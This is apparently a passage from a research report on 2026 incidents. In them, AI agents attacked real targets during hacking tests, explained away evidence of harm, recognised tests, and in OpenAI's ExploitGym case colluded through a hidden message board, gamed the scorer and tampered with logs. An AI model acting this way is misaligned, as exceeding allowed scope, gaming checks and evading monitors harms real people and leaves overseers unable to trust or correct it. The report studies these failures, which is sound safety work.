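Mythos 5 had the evidence that the maintainer was real but may not have accepted it. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked about the maintainer. In the most common, the model noticed that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the exercise's designers had planted it, although many human developers keep such a file. Another argument was that a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on a real stranger, so the maintainer could not be real. The model sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was fictional, although Anthropic had deployed the model in June 2026.

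Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 also made more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of reasoning ability does not explain them.

The researchers also questioned the agent after each turn in the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. As the attack went on, it increasingly answered that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help with the task. Another model, Opus 5, then judged what the agent had seen in the meantime. The new evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, was neutral in 6, and favoured a link in only 1.

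Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning. In the simple model, the agent's desire to finish the task lowers p, so p is no longer an independent estimate that the agent compares with V. The agent's misreading of its environment and its pursuit of the task would then be parts of one failure, and giving the agent more facts would do little to correct it.

This account covers only some of the attacks. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of attacking runs. In the rest, the reasoning did not mention such harm, so it contained no argument for dismissing it.

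The replay rules out the idea that Mythos 5 attacked merely because nobody had told it the maintainer was real. The replay does not establish what the model believed while attacking, because its answers to direct questions may not match the assumptions behind its actions, and both the answers and the written reasoning come from the model under investigation. The model might also have noticed that the replay was simulated, but it raised that possibility in only 9% of its replay runs.

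The gap between answers and actions resembles the one Kutasov and colleagues found between chats and tool use in Claude 4 models. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have generalised better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. They also suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the job, but they had no access to the training records and describe their evidence as indirect.

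Those records would also help to show whether this was goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense, which requires correct training feedback. If Mythos 5 trained only on hacking exercises with simulated targets, the feedback was correct. The model would never have lost reward by assuming that a target was simulated, just as the CoinRun agent never lost any by running right, and the assumption would have failed only when the target was real. If training instead rewarded the model for explaining away evidence of harm, the feedback was wrong.

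Biased reasoning also makes an agent harder to supervise. Anthropic analysed an earlier incident and found that its offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. The model's actions in the earlier incidents that Anthropic investigated were more excusable, because its instructions described a simulation without internet access and a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

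### Better behaviour or better guesses about the test

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether the July attack was a one-off. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts and named a permitted target. The table shows how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't try, the main reason it gave for stopping.

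| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
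| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The figure for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because 153 of its 200 runs reached the limit on text before the planned end.

The drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 is large, and Anthropic and AISI interpret such improvements differently. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed. AISI is not confident of that, because the newer Anthropic models suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't suspect one.

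Looking only at runs in which the model mentioned no such suspicion would not settle the matter, because a model can have a suspicion without writing it down. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment in 45% of its answers. The question may have prompted the thought, so this does not show that the model had been hiding it. Still, the written reasoning is a poor guide to what a model could work out. AISI's caution therefore seems right, and the improvement in the newer models' alignment remains unproven.

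A model that suspects its surroundings are fake may instead attack more freely, because it thinks nobody real is involved. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. The attacks still broke the rules of its task. Järviniemi and colleagues also note that in July Mythos 5 wrongly thought it was in a simulation, and they advise testers not to dismiss bad behaviour on the grounds that the model thought its surroundings were fake.

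### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

In the same month, OpenAI agents taking a hacking evaluation called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

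Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents developed a universal cheat within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

Mythos 5 was still seeking the flag its testers had asked for, but by means they had not allowed. The OpenAI agents seem to have replaced their assigned objective of solving the exercises with the proxy of satisfying the scorer. Mistaking real people for simulated ones would not explain that change. But the evidence about motives is imperfect here too, since, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

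### Reassurance from limited skill

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that ran through all their behaviour undetected. The first claim is about the models' abilities rather than their goals.

The report lists several ways its assessment could be wrong. The models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, and their capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. They might also recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, which would weaken the evidence from good behaviour in tests.

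Reassurance based on models' limited capability weakens as models become more capable. The OpenAI models in AISI's 100 scenarios show how quickly that could happen. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but it mainly cited practical obstacles as its reason. Its successor GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 7% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra tried in 32%. Järviniemi and colleagues think growing capability may partly explain the rise.
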